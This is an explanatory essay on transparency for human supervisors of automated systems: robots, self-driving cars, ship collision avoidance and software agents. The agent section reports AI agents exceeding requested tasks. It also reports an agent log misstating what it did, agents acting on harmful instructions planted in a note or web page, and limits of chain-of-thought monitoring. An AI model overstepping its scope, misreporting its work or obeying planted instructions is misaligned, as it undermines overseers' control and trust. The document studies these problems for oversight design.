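In this example, the robot invites the worker to within one metre, although elsewhere in the paper it stops when a worker comes closer than 1.5 metres. Guided mode may have a different limit, or its rule may take priority, but the paper does not specify which rules override others. A worker who had learned the 1.5-metre rule from an earlier explanation would have good reason to ask about the difference.

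Xu and colleagues offer no evidence that workers benefit. They wrote the dialogue to illustrate the system and simulated it with a few rules. No worker used it, so it is unknown whether people would ask such questions on a noisy site, understand "visibility confidence", or restart work more safely. The design's advantage is that the robot's answers come from the same record that determined its action, so they faithfully report the rule it applied. The measurements behind those answers can still be wrong. If the camera wrongly places a worker 1.2 metres away, the robot will correctly report that it stopped because of the 1.5-metre limit, and the worker will still have to notice the measurement error.

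### Specific explanations when perception is wrong

A vague explanation can hide perception errors that a detailed one could reveal. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects passengers. At Oxford, 39 people each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality driving simulator while the car explained its actions aloud.

On one ride, the explanations were vague, using "road users" for pedestrians and "traffic signs" for traffic lights, which hid any mistakes about what the car had detected. On the other two rides, the explanations were specific, as in "stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". One of these rides had one error in 22 explanations, and the other had 12 in 24. The errors included calling a pedestrian a cyclist and describing a green light as switched off. The errors never affected the car's driving. After each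 ride, participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

| Average | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses when confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Participants felt no safer on the ride with vague explanations than on the ride where only one of the specific explanations was wrong. When half of the specific explanations were wrong, participants were more anxious than on either of the other rides. They also wanted to take over more than on the ride with vague explanations, but not significantly more than on the ride with one wrong explanation.

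This anxiety is mostly a drawback for a passenger who cannot intervene, but it could be useful to a safety driver, because a car that mistakes pedestrians for cyclists may soon make a more serious error. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that showing operators such flaws could help them recognise when to take control, and that the right level of detail depends on who receives the explanation. Their experiment could not test this, since participants could not take over and no error put them in danger.

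Explanations by purpose can easily be vague too. "Stopping to let a road user cross" sounds correct whether the car has detected a pedestrian, a cyclist or a dog. The display can avoid this by naming what the car has detected, as in "stopping to let a cyclist cross". A supervisor who sees a pedestrian instead can easily spot the mistake.

### When "it intends to yield" is true

The main objection to explaining machines by their purposes is that such explanations can be plausible without being faithful. The safety driver's belief that a traffic cone had stopped the car is one example. Software can also produce such explanations, as the lane change in Montese's scene shows.

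Some driving models write out their reasoning before choosing a path, but this reasoning may have little effect on the path. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this by training versions of several models on about 50,000 driving situations, leaving out different information each time. Planning scores hardly changed without the written reasoning, but fell sharply without the car's own speed, recent movement and route. One version with neither camera images nor written reasoning did as well as or better than a version with everything. A model that writes out its reasoning might therefore write "stopping for the pedestrian" when its path depends mostly on the car already slowing down.

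Comparing separately trained versions shows that a model can plan without written reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a model that writes out its reasoning uses that reasoning to plan. Song and colleagues therefore also analysed the models' internal attention, which went mainly to the car's own state and movement during planning and less to the reasoning. The two general-purpose models they trained were small, one with 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

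A false purpose can mislead other road users as well as the supervisor. *Explain It for Safety*, by Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, argues that a car could reduce the risk of collision by explaining its situation to others. For example, it could tell an oncoming car that it has to swerve around an obstacle, and the oncoming car might then move aside. But if a car announced that it was yielding and then drove on, a cyclist who believed the message could ride in front of it.

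For "it intends to yield to the pedestrian" to be a faithful explanation, four things should be true:

1. The planner receives information about the pedestrian.
2. This information affects the decision. In the same place without the pedestrian, the car would drive on.
3. The planner chooses the action because it lets the pedestrian go first. If it could not stop in time, it would look for another way to do this, and it would set off once the pedestrian had crossed.
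4. The message comes from this decision, and not from separate software that describes the scene afterwards.

These conditions are easiest to check in a planner that compares the penalties for its options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each second of delay adds 1 penalty point and making a pedestrian wait adds 20. Stopping for six seconds adds 6 points and driving on adds 20, so the car stops. If an engineer removes the penalty for making the pedestrian wait, driving on adds no points and the car no longer stops, which shows that it had been stopping to yield to the pedestrian.

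An emergency brake that reacts to any object within eight metres could stop the car in the same place. It would meet the first two conditions if its sensor detected the pedestrian, but not the third, because it would brake the same way for a rubbish bin. The faithful explanation of its braking would be "object within eight metres".

Some software agents are programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI), so they can look up the goal behind an action. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends these agents to answer why they did one thing instead of another, which also makes their explanations shorter. The purpose is part of the program, but the agent's beliefs about the world can still be wrong.

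A neural network trained to imitate human drivers has no such list of goals. Developers can still test it in simulation by removing the pedestrian, replacing her with a bin, or blocking the place where the car would normally stop. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines such simulations with language models that write the explanations. The method improved the accuracy of predictions about goals by 23% for four of the models, compared with other methods. The accuracy of predictions about actions stayed about the same, although a supervisor mainly needs to know what the car will do next.

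Test results can guide the wording on the display. If tests show that the car stops for pedestrians, but not that it does so to let them go first, "stopping for a pedestrian" is accurate, while "yielding" implies a purpose that hasn't been shown. If the car also stops when the pedestrian is removed, the display should not give the pedestrian as a reason.

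## Navigators supervising collision avoidance on ships

A collision avoidance system can propose a manoeuvre 20 minutes before two ships would meet, which gives a navigator time to read an explanation. A safety driver, by comparison, may have only seconds to judge what a car is doing. However, ships take a long time to turn or slow down, so a navigator who notices a mistake late may be unable to correct it.

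*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a collision avoidance system works. The system detects other vessels, predicts their movements and compares possible courses and speeds for its own ship. It looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, follows the international collision regulations (COLREGs) and stays close to the planned route. The navigator, who in some designs works from a centre ashore, then approves the manoeuvre or takes control. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* and found that unsafe actions by remote operators cluster around emergencies and handovers of control.

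According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), two regulations matter most when ships cross. The ship that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way, while the other keeps its course and speed. The ship giving way should also pass behind the other. Navigators judge whether there is a danger of collision by the closest point of approach, which is the smallest distance that will separate the ships if neither changes course or speed.

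### From the bridge to layers on a screen

For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work. The resulting task analysis describes the goals and decisions involved in avoiding a collision, and the information a person would need to supervise a system that avoids collisions in the navigator's place.

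The analysis did not settle how much of this information to display at once. Showing everything could overload the navigator, and showing one or two items could hide the system's reasoning. Van de Merwe (2023), in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, therefore sorted the information by the steps through which the system processes it:

1. What the system has perceived: the vessels and objects it has detected.
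2. How it has judged the conflict: which vessels pose a risk, and which ship must give way.
3. What it has decided: the manoeuvre.
4. What it will do: the changes of course and speed as it carries out the manoeuvre.

The display adds these layers in nearly the opposite order. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues reason that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, so their simplest display combines the decision with the planned actions. For two ships meeting head-on, it shows a 12-degree turn to starboard, the letters "GW" for "give way", and the ship's track over the next three six-minute steps.

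The next version adds the system's analysis. It colours the most dangerous ship red and another relevant ship orange, and marks where the navigator's own ship can manoeuvre. The fullest version also circles every detected vessel in green and lists the state of the system's sensors.

### One crossing encounter

In an invented example, a cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Another ship is 4.3 nautical miles further east and 4.0 further north, heading west at the same speed. The system can calculate the closest approach from the other ship's relative position, r, and relative velocity, v:

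time to closest approach = −(r · v) / |v|²

Here r is (4.3, 4.0) and v is (−12, −12), so the ships would be closest after 99.6 / 288 = 0.35 hours, or about 21 minutes, when they would be 0.2 miles apart. If the cargo ship turns 30 degrees to starboard, their closest distance would be 1.3 miles, after about 17 minutes, ignoring the time it takes to turn.

| Layer | What the display shows | A mistake the navigator could notice |
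|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Motor vessel to starboard, 5.9 miles away, heading west at 12 knots | A fishing boat in view has no marker |
| Judged | Crossing; closest approach 0.2 miles, minimum 0.5; give way | The other vessel cannot manoeuvre freely, so different rules apply |
| Decided | Turn 30 degrees to starboard, keep speed | The turn leads towards shallow water |
| Will do | Track for the next 18 minutes, passing behind at 1.3 miles | The track passes too close to another ship |

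If the system has missed a fishing boat on the new track, its decision and planned track will look just as sound as they would if the boat weren't there. The navigator can see that the boat's marker is missing only in the layer of perceived objects, which comes last in van de Merwe and colleagues' order. Starting with the decision is efficient when the system's perception is right, but a navigator who stops there cannot discover a perception error.

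The planned track also depends on an assumption about the other ship. If that ship slows to 6 knots just as the cargo ship turns, the calculated closest approach is again 0.2 miles, so the turn has not increased the distance. A display that draws both future tracks should therefore show "assumes other ship keeps course and speed".

### An experiment with 34 navigators

Van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 traffic situations to test the layers. In low-complexity situations, the navigator's own ship could turn in any direction to avoid a collision. In high-complexity situations, other ships or objects such as a buoy blocked some of the possible manoeuvres. Two independent navigators checked the situations for realism, and two others reviewed the display. Participants were to act as supervisors and evaluate how understandable the situations were at different levels of transparency.

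Thirty-four navigators took part in the experiment. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports that transparency had effects on situation awareness and task performance, but none on mental workload. This is useful to designers because each layer of transparency gives navigators more to read, which could add to their workload. The thesis concludes that insight into a system's reasoning is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision.

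The prepared situations were simpler than real traffic. The navigator's own ship was in conflict with only one other ship at a time, and there was no bad weather or technical failure. The layer of perceived objects would probably matter most when a sensor fails. Understanding what a system plans to do is also a different task from recognising that the plan is bad.

### The agent transparency model

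Many experiments outside shipping arrange information by what the person needs to know about the machine. They use the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It applies Endsley's three levels of awareness to an "agent", meaning a system that acts with some independence:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plan. In the crossing example, the ship is turning to starboard to give way.
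- Level 2 covers its reasoning. The other ship is to starboard and would pass too close.
- Level 3 covers its predictions and their uncertainty. The ship should pass behind at 1.3 miles if the other ship keeps its course and speed.

The levels don't correspond exactly to van de Merwe's layers. For instance, a list of detected vessels belongs to the start of the system's processing but is also part of the reasoning a supervisor may want to check. Researchers have disagreed about which information belongs to which level, so two studies of "level 2" may have tested different displays.

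Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments on transparency in safety-critical fields. They found 17, of which eight used the SAT model. About half were military, and none concerned ships. The results depended on what participants had to do:

| Task | Studies | Main results |
|---|---|---|
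| Respond to a system's proposals | 6 | Better decisions in most studies that measured them, no added workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, usually without added workload |
| Monitor only | 6 | No clear pattern |

A navigator who approves or rejects a manoeuvre is responding to a proposal. Three studies of this type of task found that transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, while a fourth found no effect. These studies are the most relevant evidence for the navigator's decision because they measured both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proposals.

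However, 12 of the 17 studies used students or other people without professional experience of the task. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. In one study, transparency improved awareness when SAGAT was used to test what participants knew, but not when participants rated their own awareness.

The most important exception comes from a nuclear control room. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson describe three experiments with licensed operators. Transparency helped in the two experiments where it concerned automation of individual components. In the third, software ran the procedures for the whole plant, and separate screens showed what the software was doing. Operators with these screens detected fewer deviations and checked the system's information less.

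Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the software, and that the extra screens distracted them. A collision avoidance system that steers the ship resembles the third experiment more than the other two. This supports drawing the layers on the chart or radar picture that navigators already watch.

### The future as navigators prefer to see it

Experiments with maritime displays have produced less consistent benefits. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested display layers of labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen (Endsley's level 3). But in SAGAT tests, the layers did not improve situation awareness equally at all levels, and the researchers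 observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

A predicted track may encourage passivity because navigators can agree with it without making their own forecast. Similarly, Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) quotes a seafarer who fears that crews will become less alert because "they expect the system to alert them about absolutely everything".

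Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, found a similar preference for seeing what would happen next. Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them students, sailed simulated ships through encounters with two other vessels. In some encounters, they had a system from the equipment company Wärtsilä that suggested changes of course or speed. In group interviews, they said its "play ahead" function, which simulates a manoeuvre on the chart, contributed most to safety.

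The navigators also called the system a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it generated its suggestions. It assumed that other ships would keep their course and speed, and did not account for how those ships might have to avoid one another. The navigators said good seamanship includes an overview of the whole situation and of how their own actions affect others, and they did not think an algorithm could have it.

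The navigators' reactions depended on when they first disagreed with the system. If an early suggestion conflicted with their own plan, they generally dismissed the system as useless or even dangerous. If the early suggestions matched their plans, they seemed more tolerant of later conflicts. Good advice in easy encounters could therefore make navigators too willing to accept bad advice in harder ones. The researchers did not measure the quality of the navigators' decisions, so we can't tell from the interviews whether this happened.

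### Confidence and compliance

If navigators follow a system too readily, telling them how confident it is might make them more selective. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) tested this in a simple simulated collision avoidance task. Participants received advice from an aid that was highly reliable but sometimes wrong. Some recommendations came with a single measure of confidence based on how difficult the encounter was.

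People who followed the aid stayed farther from the other ship. The confidence measure did not make people follow the aid more often or manoeuvre more safely.

A confidence measure could help navigators even if it didn't change their compliance, meaning how often they follow the aid's recommendations. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 encounters, and a navigator follows 90 of its recommendations, of which 81 are right and 9 are wrong. With a helpful confidence measure, the navigator might still follow 90, but with 88 right and 2 wrong, which is seven fewer wrong ones. In the experiment, however, safety did not improve while compliance stayed the same, so there was no sign of such a benefit.

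Telling participants before the task which features of an encounter the aid used for its recommendations had more effect. In the first of Pharmer and colleagues' 2025 experiments, this information made participants follow the aid more often and perform better. Navigators also don't have to read instructions given beforehand while another ship is approaching. However, following a mostly reliable aid more often can improve performance by itself, so the improvement does not show that participants judged individual recommendations better.

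People may also accept advice for reasons that have little to do with distance. *Decision aiding for nautical collision avoidance* (Wickens, 2020) found in two earlier experiments that participants relied heavily but not totally on an aid. They tended to accept recommendations that followed the rules of the road, even when these reduced safety. In the crossing example, a 30-degree turn to port would keep the ships 1.7 miles apart, further than the turn to starboard, but the cargo ship would cross ahead of the other ship. A display that gives only distances would make the wrong turn look better, and one that gives only the rule would hide the difference in distance.

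### Why this manoeuvre and not another

Jose and colleagues designed a display that compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and one alternative. Their system penalises each possible manoeuvre for doing badly on objectives such as avoiding collisions, then chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. To explain the choice, it finds the objective on which the chosen manoeuvre has the biggest advantage over the alternative and generates a short text about, for example, the closest approach or the relevant rule.

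The following penalties for the crossing example are invented.

| Objective | Turn to starboard | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a collision | 3 | 2 |
| Follow the regulations | 0 | 10 |
| Stay on the planned course | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 16 |

The system would turn to starboard and explain that a turn to port breaks a rule. This explanation is faithful in that the penalty for breaking the rule contributed to the choice. But the method considers only objectives on which the chosen manoeuvre does better, so the explanation would omit the lower collision penalty for turning to port. The naval evidence display, by contrast, was designed to show evidence on both sides.

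Four experienced officers used the display to judge four simulated encounters. All of them accepted the proposed manoeuvre in both encounters with a single vessel. In the two encounters with two vessels, one officer declined it in one and three declined it in the other. Those three wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the regulations. They may have understood the system's reasons and still had a better plan, which depended on talking to the other ships, something the system could not do.

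The officers generally found the comparisons useful for understanding the system, but were less sure they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One paid little attention to the explanation in a simple encounter because the track was clear enough, while another thought explanations could save time when several ships were involved. Three wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

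These are opinions from a very small study with no control group working without explanations. The officers could pause and rewind the videos, and the simulated system had perfect data on the other vessels' positions. The study therefore gives designers a reason to offer comparisons on request, but it does not show that comparisons improve decisions.

### When to explain

Navigators may want an explanation most when the system chooses a manoeuvre. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people with varying maritime experience to judge an autonomous ship as another vessel approached from starboard. Trust grew during routine sailing, dropped sharply while the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end. Participants trusted the ship more when its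 manoeuvre followed the regulations and was well timed than when it came too early or at the last moment.

A drop in trust at that stage can be healthy, because it may lead the navigator to check the plan. An explanation that simply removes the doubt would be harmful if the plan were wrong. Showing the judged risk and the rule before the turn begins would be better, because the navigator can still compare them with the traffic.

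*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 maritime professionals and students about their trust in a simulated assistant. Participants viewed images of two encounters, one in simple traffic and one in crowded traffic. They saw each encounter first without help and then with the assistant's decision, along with scores for the importance of speed and rudder. Trust was moderate and did not differ significantly between the two encounters.

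Few respondents said they had changed their intended action after seeing the assistant. This does not necessarily mean they ignored it, since their own decisions were mostly right and the assistant's were always right. Respondents worried about over-reliance, and one feared that the officer on watch "would stop thinking by himself". The survey could not test for over-reliance because the assistant never gave bad advice.

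### Which layer helps with which judgement

Navigators deciding whether to accept a manoeuvre should see the system's reasoning, meaning how it judged the conflict. This layer has the best evidence behind it, though mainly from military tasks. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues that the National Academies describe, adding an agent's reasons made people better at both using good advice and rejecting bad advice. The nuclear operators also reported better awareness when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. The four ship's officers' comments also favour showing the reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence.

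The evidence that navigators want a layer is strongest for the one showing what the ship will do, but its effect on their awareness is less certain. Among the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, displaying the flight paths of unmanned aircraft improved supervisors' awareness. But awareness did not improve when a robot's descriptions of what it saw and did were extended to include the predicted outcome, such as avoiding a collision. Given the passivity that Madsen and colleagues observed, designers should not treat navigators' preference for predicted tracks as proof that the tracks improve their decisions.

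The effects of the layers are difficult to separate further because all 17 experiments in the review added each new layer to the ones before it. These experiments can show what reasons add to a display that already contains a plan, but not how well people would do with the reasons alone. Likewise, the effects on awareness and performance in the experiment with 34 navigators are better evidence for transparency as a whole than for any one layer.

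The layer of perceived objects has the least separate support, but leaving it out would be risky. A practical display could always show a small marker on every detected vessel, along with the planned track and a short reason for it. The navigator could open sensor details and alternative manoeuvres when needed. The navigator must also be able to act on this information because, as van de Merwe points out, transparency has limited effect without a means of control.

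## People approving the actions of software agents

A person supervising a software agent often has more direct control than a navigator or a safety driver, because many agents wait for permission before they act. The difficulty is the number of requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts in the company's coding agent present developers with dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. Most of the commands are probably safe, but the developer has to notice any that aren't.

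### What an approval request shows

An approval request shows an action, such as a command to run, a message and its recipient, or a system setting and its new value. The agent may add a reason, and the person may already have seen a plan that includes the action. Permissions determine which actions need approval. For example, an agent might be allowed to read any file in a project but have to ask before changing one.

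*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The person can edit the plan before the agent starts. The screen then lists each action with a short description, next to a live view of the browser and regular screenshots. The person can open or hide details, as in the layered ship displays. The agent must get approval before doing anything irreversible.

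The person should give the action more weight than the reason or the plan, because the action determines what will happen, while the other two are text the agent wrote.

### A request to delete files

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to free up disk space. The agent asks to delete a folder called "build" and gives the reason "These files are no longer needed". The table shows how the danger of deleting the folder depends on the circumstances.

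| What differs | Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The folder contains only files that software can regenerate | The developer loses a few minutes |
| Scope | The command covers every folder whose name starts with "build" | The agent also deletes "building-plans" |
| Reversibility | A colleague has saved the only copy of a report in the folder | Nobody can recover the report |
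| Instruction | The developer had asked only for a spelling correction | The agent deletes files that the developer wanted to keep |
| Environment | The agent is working on the company's live web server, not on a test copy | Customers cannot use the website until someone repairs it |

The command changes only in the second row. In the last three rows, the developer would see the same command and reason as in the harmless case, so the request has to include more than those two.

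Professional developers mention all four cues. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 82% were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81% when its scope was clearly limited. Two thirds were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. If the request involved deletion, 69% were less willing to grant it, and 23% would never allow it. One interviewee relied on backups and Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files, so that mistakes could be undone.

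An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something that doesn't fit the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and the agent changed others too.

Anthropic made a similar distinction when it rated agents' actions on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, from a fully reversible change in the local workspace (0), through deleting rows from a live company database (7), to irreversible harm to the whole company (10). The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The scales have to be separate because a user may want a permanent deletion, and an agent may make a reversible change that nobody wanted.

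Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. For the folder with the report, a prompt might read: "Delete 212 files. 211 can be regenerated. No other copy of report.docx found." Ordinary software could work out these facts without relying on the agent's description. The survey shows which cues developers mention, but the researchers did not test whether prompts that display them improve decisions.

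### Reviewing plans and approving steps

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people get better results from an agent if they can correct it. They analysed data from 248 people, recruited online, who supervised the agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the agent's initial plans were correct and three were flawed. The table shows how often the agent carried out a task correctly in each group.

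| Task | Initial plan | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The groups did not differ significantly overall, but the effect of each kind of control varied by task. Editing the plan helped when the plan was flawed and did harm when it was already correct. Approving steps helped with the trip task, where the agent had a correct plan but often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. A person who had approved that plan and stopped watching would have missed the mistake.

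Participants were poor at recognising flawed plans. Among those who could not edit them, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct result. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but the plan would have looked sensible to anyone who forgot it. The agent's success rates are out of date because it ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, but the finding that people trust plausible plans may still hold.

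People can also set rules in advance instead of deciding each time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising an agent with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The first group decided on every action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

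The first group blocked 60% of the excessive actions, the second 54% and the third 40%. Participants in the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. The difference between the second and third groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the third group later, but the results were similar without them.

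One of the excessive actions was to permanently delete an old work timesheet. About 35% of the first group, 36% of the second, and 59% of those in the third group who received the request approved it. Many people therefore approved the deletion despite the word "permanently", though they might have been more careful with their own files. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so their sense of control did not indicate how much they had blocked.

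### Finding mistakes in the record

People who let an agent finish before checking its work have to find any mistakes in the record of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this, each with 12 people. In the first, employees of a large technology company used the agent Magentic-UI. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices. Participants found the record long and repetitive.

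The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped participants find errors faster, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer had often justified this by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. A clearer record evidently does not guarantee better judgement, though the sizes of these effects are uncertain because each study had only 12 participants.

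Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar problem when 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code when an automatic check failed, but when the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it and felt highly confident. In some cases they missed it because they had run only generic checks that could not reveal it. A wrong deletion can also go unnoticed, because nothing fails until somebody needs the file.

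### What is known about professionals

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Neither figure measures how well users recognise dangerous actions. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, careful users could approve 97% of requests and still reject every dangerous one. Users may also reject a plan simply to improve it.

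Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each worked through a coding session in which the researchers had replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated AI check blocked 89% of the same commands.

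The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for many users. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that constant approval requests tire people, but points out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

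Experienced users seem to replace some approvals with interruptions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary of the same research by jc-aiwiki, this share rises to over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Users can interrupt an agent to correct a bad approach, but they can't react in time to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

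Developers' own accounts are more favourable than the experiment's results. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 21% approved them by default and 34% had become less careful over time. Almost three quarters believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% had doubts about whether agents took the actions they claimed to take. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct, a shortcut that failed participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

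He et al. and Yan studied ordinary users, and these results concern people who work with software. None of the studies included trained operators approving an agent's actions in a place such as a hospital or power station. Such operators might be more careful because they know the system and are responsible for the outcome, but they might also get used to approving requests, as the testers did.

### Opening a dangerous file

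An approver also has to decide when an agent's behaviour becomes unsafe. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 492 risky computer tasks and used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether they had behaved safely. The paper compared two sets of instructions for this judge. One asked only whether the agent showed awareness of the risk, for example by warning the user or refusing, while the other also asked whether the agent seemed to intend to carry out the harmful action.

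In one task, a user tells the agent to open a note and do as many of the tasks in it as it can. Notes of this kind contain harmful instructions, such as a command to delete system files. The agent first opens the note in a text editor. The judge rated this step "unsafe" when it considered only awareness and "safe" when it also considered intention. The second rating is more sensible, because the agent had not yet read the note and opening it does not carry out the instructions.

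Yang and colleagues counted a task as unsafe if the judge objected to any step, so one such verdict can change the result for a whole task. For a GPT-4o agent working with files like this one, 95.2% of tasks were counted as unsafe when the judge considered only awareness, and 69.6% when it also considered intention. The category had only 23 tasks, so about four of them accounted for the drop. The average across all categories fell only from 89.9% to 85.1%, which the researchers call a minor difference, and the proportion of unsafe tasks rose for office software.

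The comparison shows that the judge's instructions matter, but not which set is more accurate overall, because it included no human verdicts. The agent and the judge were also the same model, so they may have missed the same problems.

An approver can apply the same distinction by letting the agent open the note but refusing a later request to run the command in it. The agent's apparent intention is not enough to judge an action by, because agents in RiOSWorld often clicked on pop-up advertisements by mistake while trying to close them. An agent may also have the relevant information and fail to act on it. In *SEAM* (2026), agents using a DeepSeek model received the page with the decisive fact before they acted, but they still confirmed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared.

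### Why an agent's reason is weak evidence

The agent's request to delete the "build" folder comes with an explanation that the files are no longer needed. A language model generates both the explanation and the command, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the command. The model may have proposed the deletion because similar tasks in its training data included one, or because a web page in its input contained a hidden instruction. The explanation would sound plausible in either case. By comparison, the concept labels in CW-Net were often wrong, but they came from percentages that the car used to choose its path.

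A model's written reasoning is better evidence when the task is difficult. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that most leading AI systems use an architecture in which long sequences of reasoning have to pass through the text the model writes. A model working on a complicated plan therefore has to write down some of its intermediate steps. Deleting a folder takes much less reasoning, so the model may need to write down very little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) also says monitoring is most effective against harms that require complex reasoning. Users may not see all of this text, and 42% of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues sometimes skim or skip what they do see. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems, but warns that the properties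 they depend on, such as text-based reasoning, may not last.

An agent's account of what it has done can be wrong. In one pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart but the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. Plans can also mislead. An agent planning a trip to Japan often went wrong even when its plan was correct, yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that experienced developers may treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

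A stated reason is still useful if it contains something the person can check. Suppose an agent requests permission to delete a folder and gives the reason that the disk is almost full. The approval screen could show the free space next to this claim, and if half the disk is empty, the developer knows the reason is false. If the disk is almost full, the reason is true but may not explain why the agent chose this folder. The agent's makers could test whether disk space affects the choice by repeating the task on a system with plenty of room. But the developer deciding on the request has to look at which files the command would delete and whether they could be recovered.
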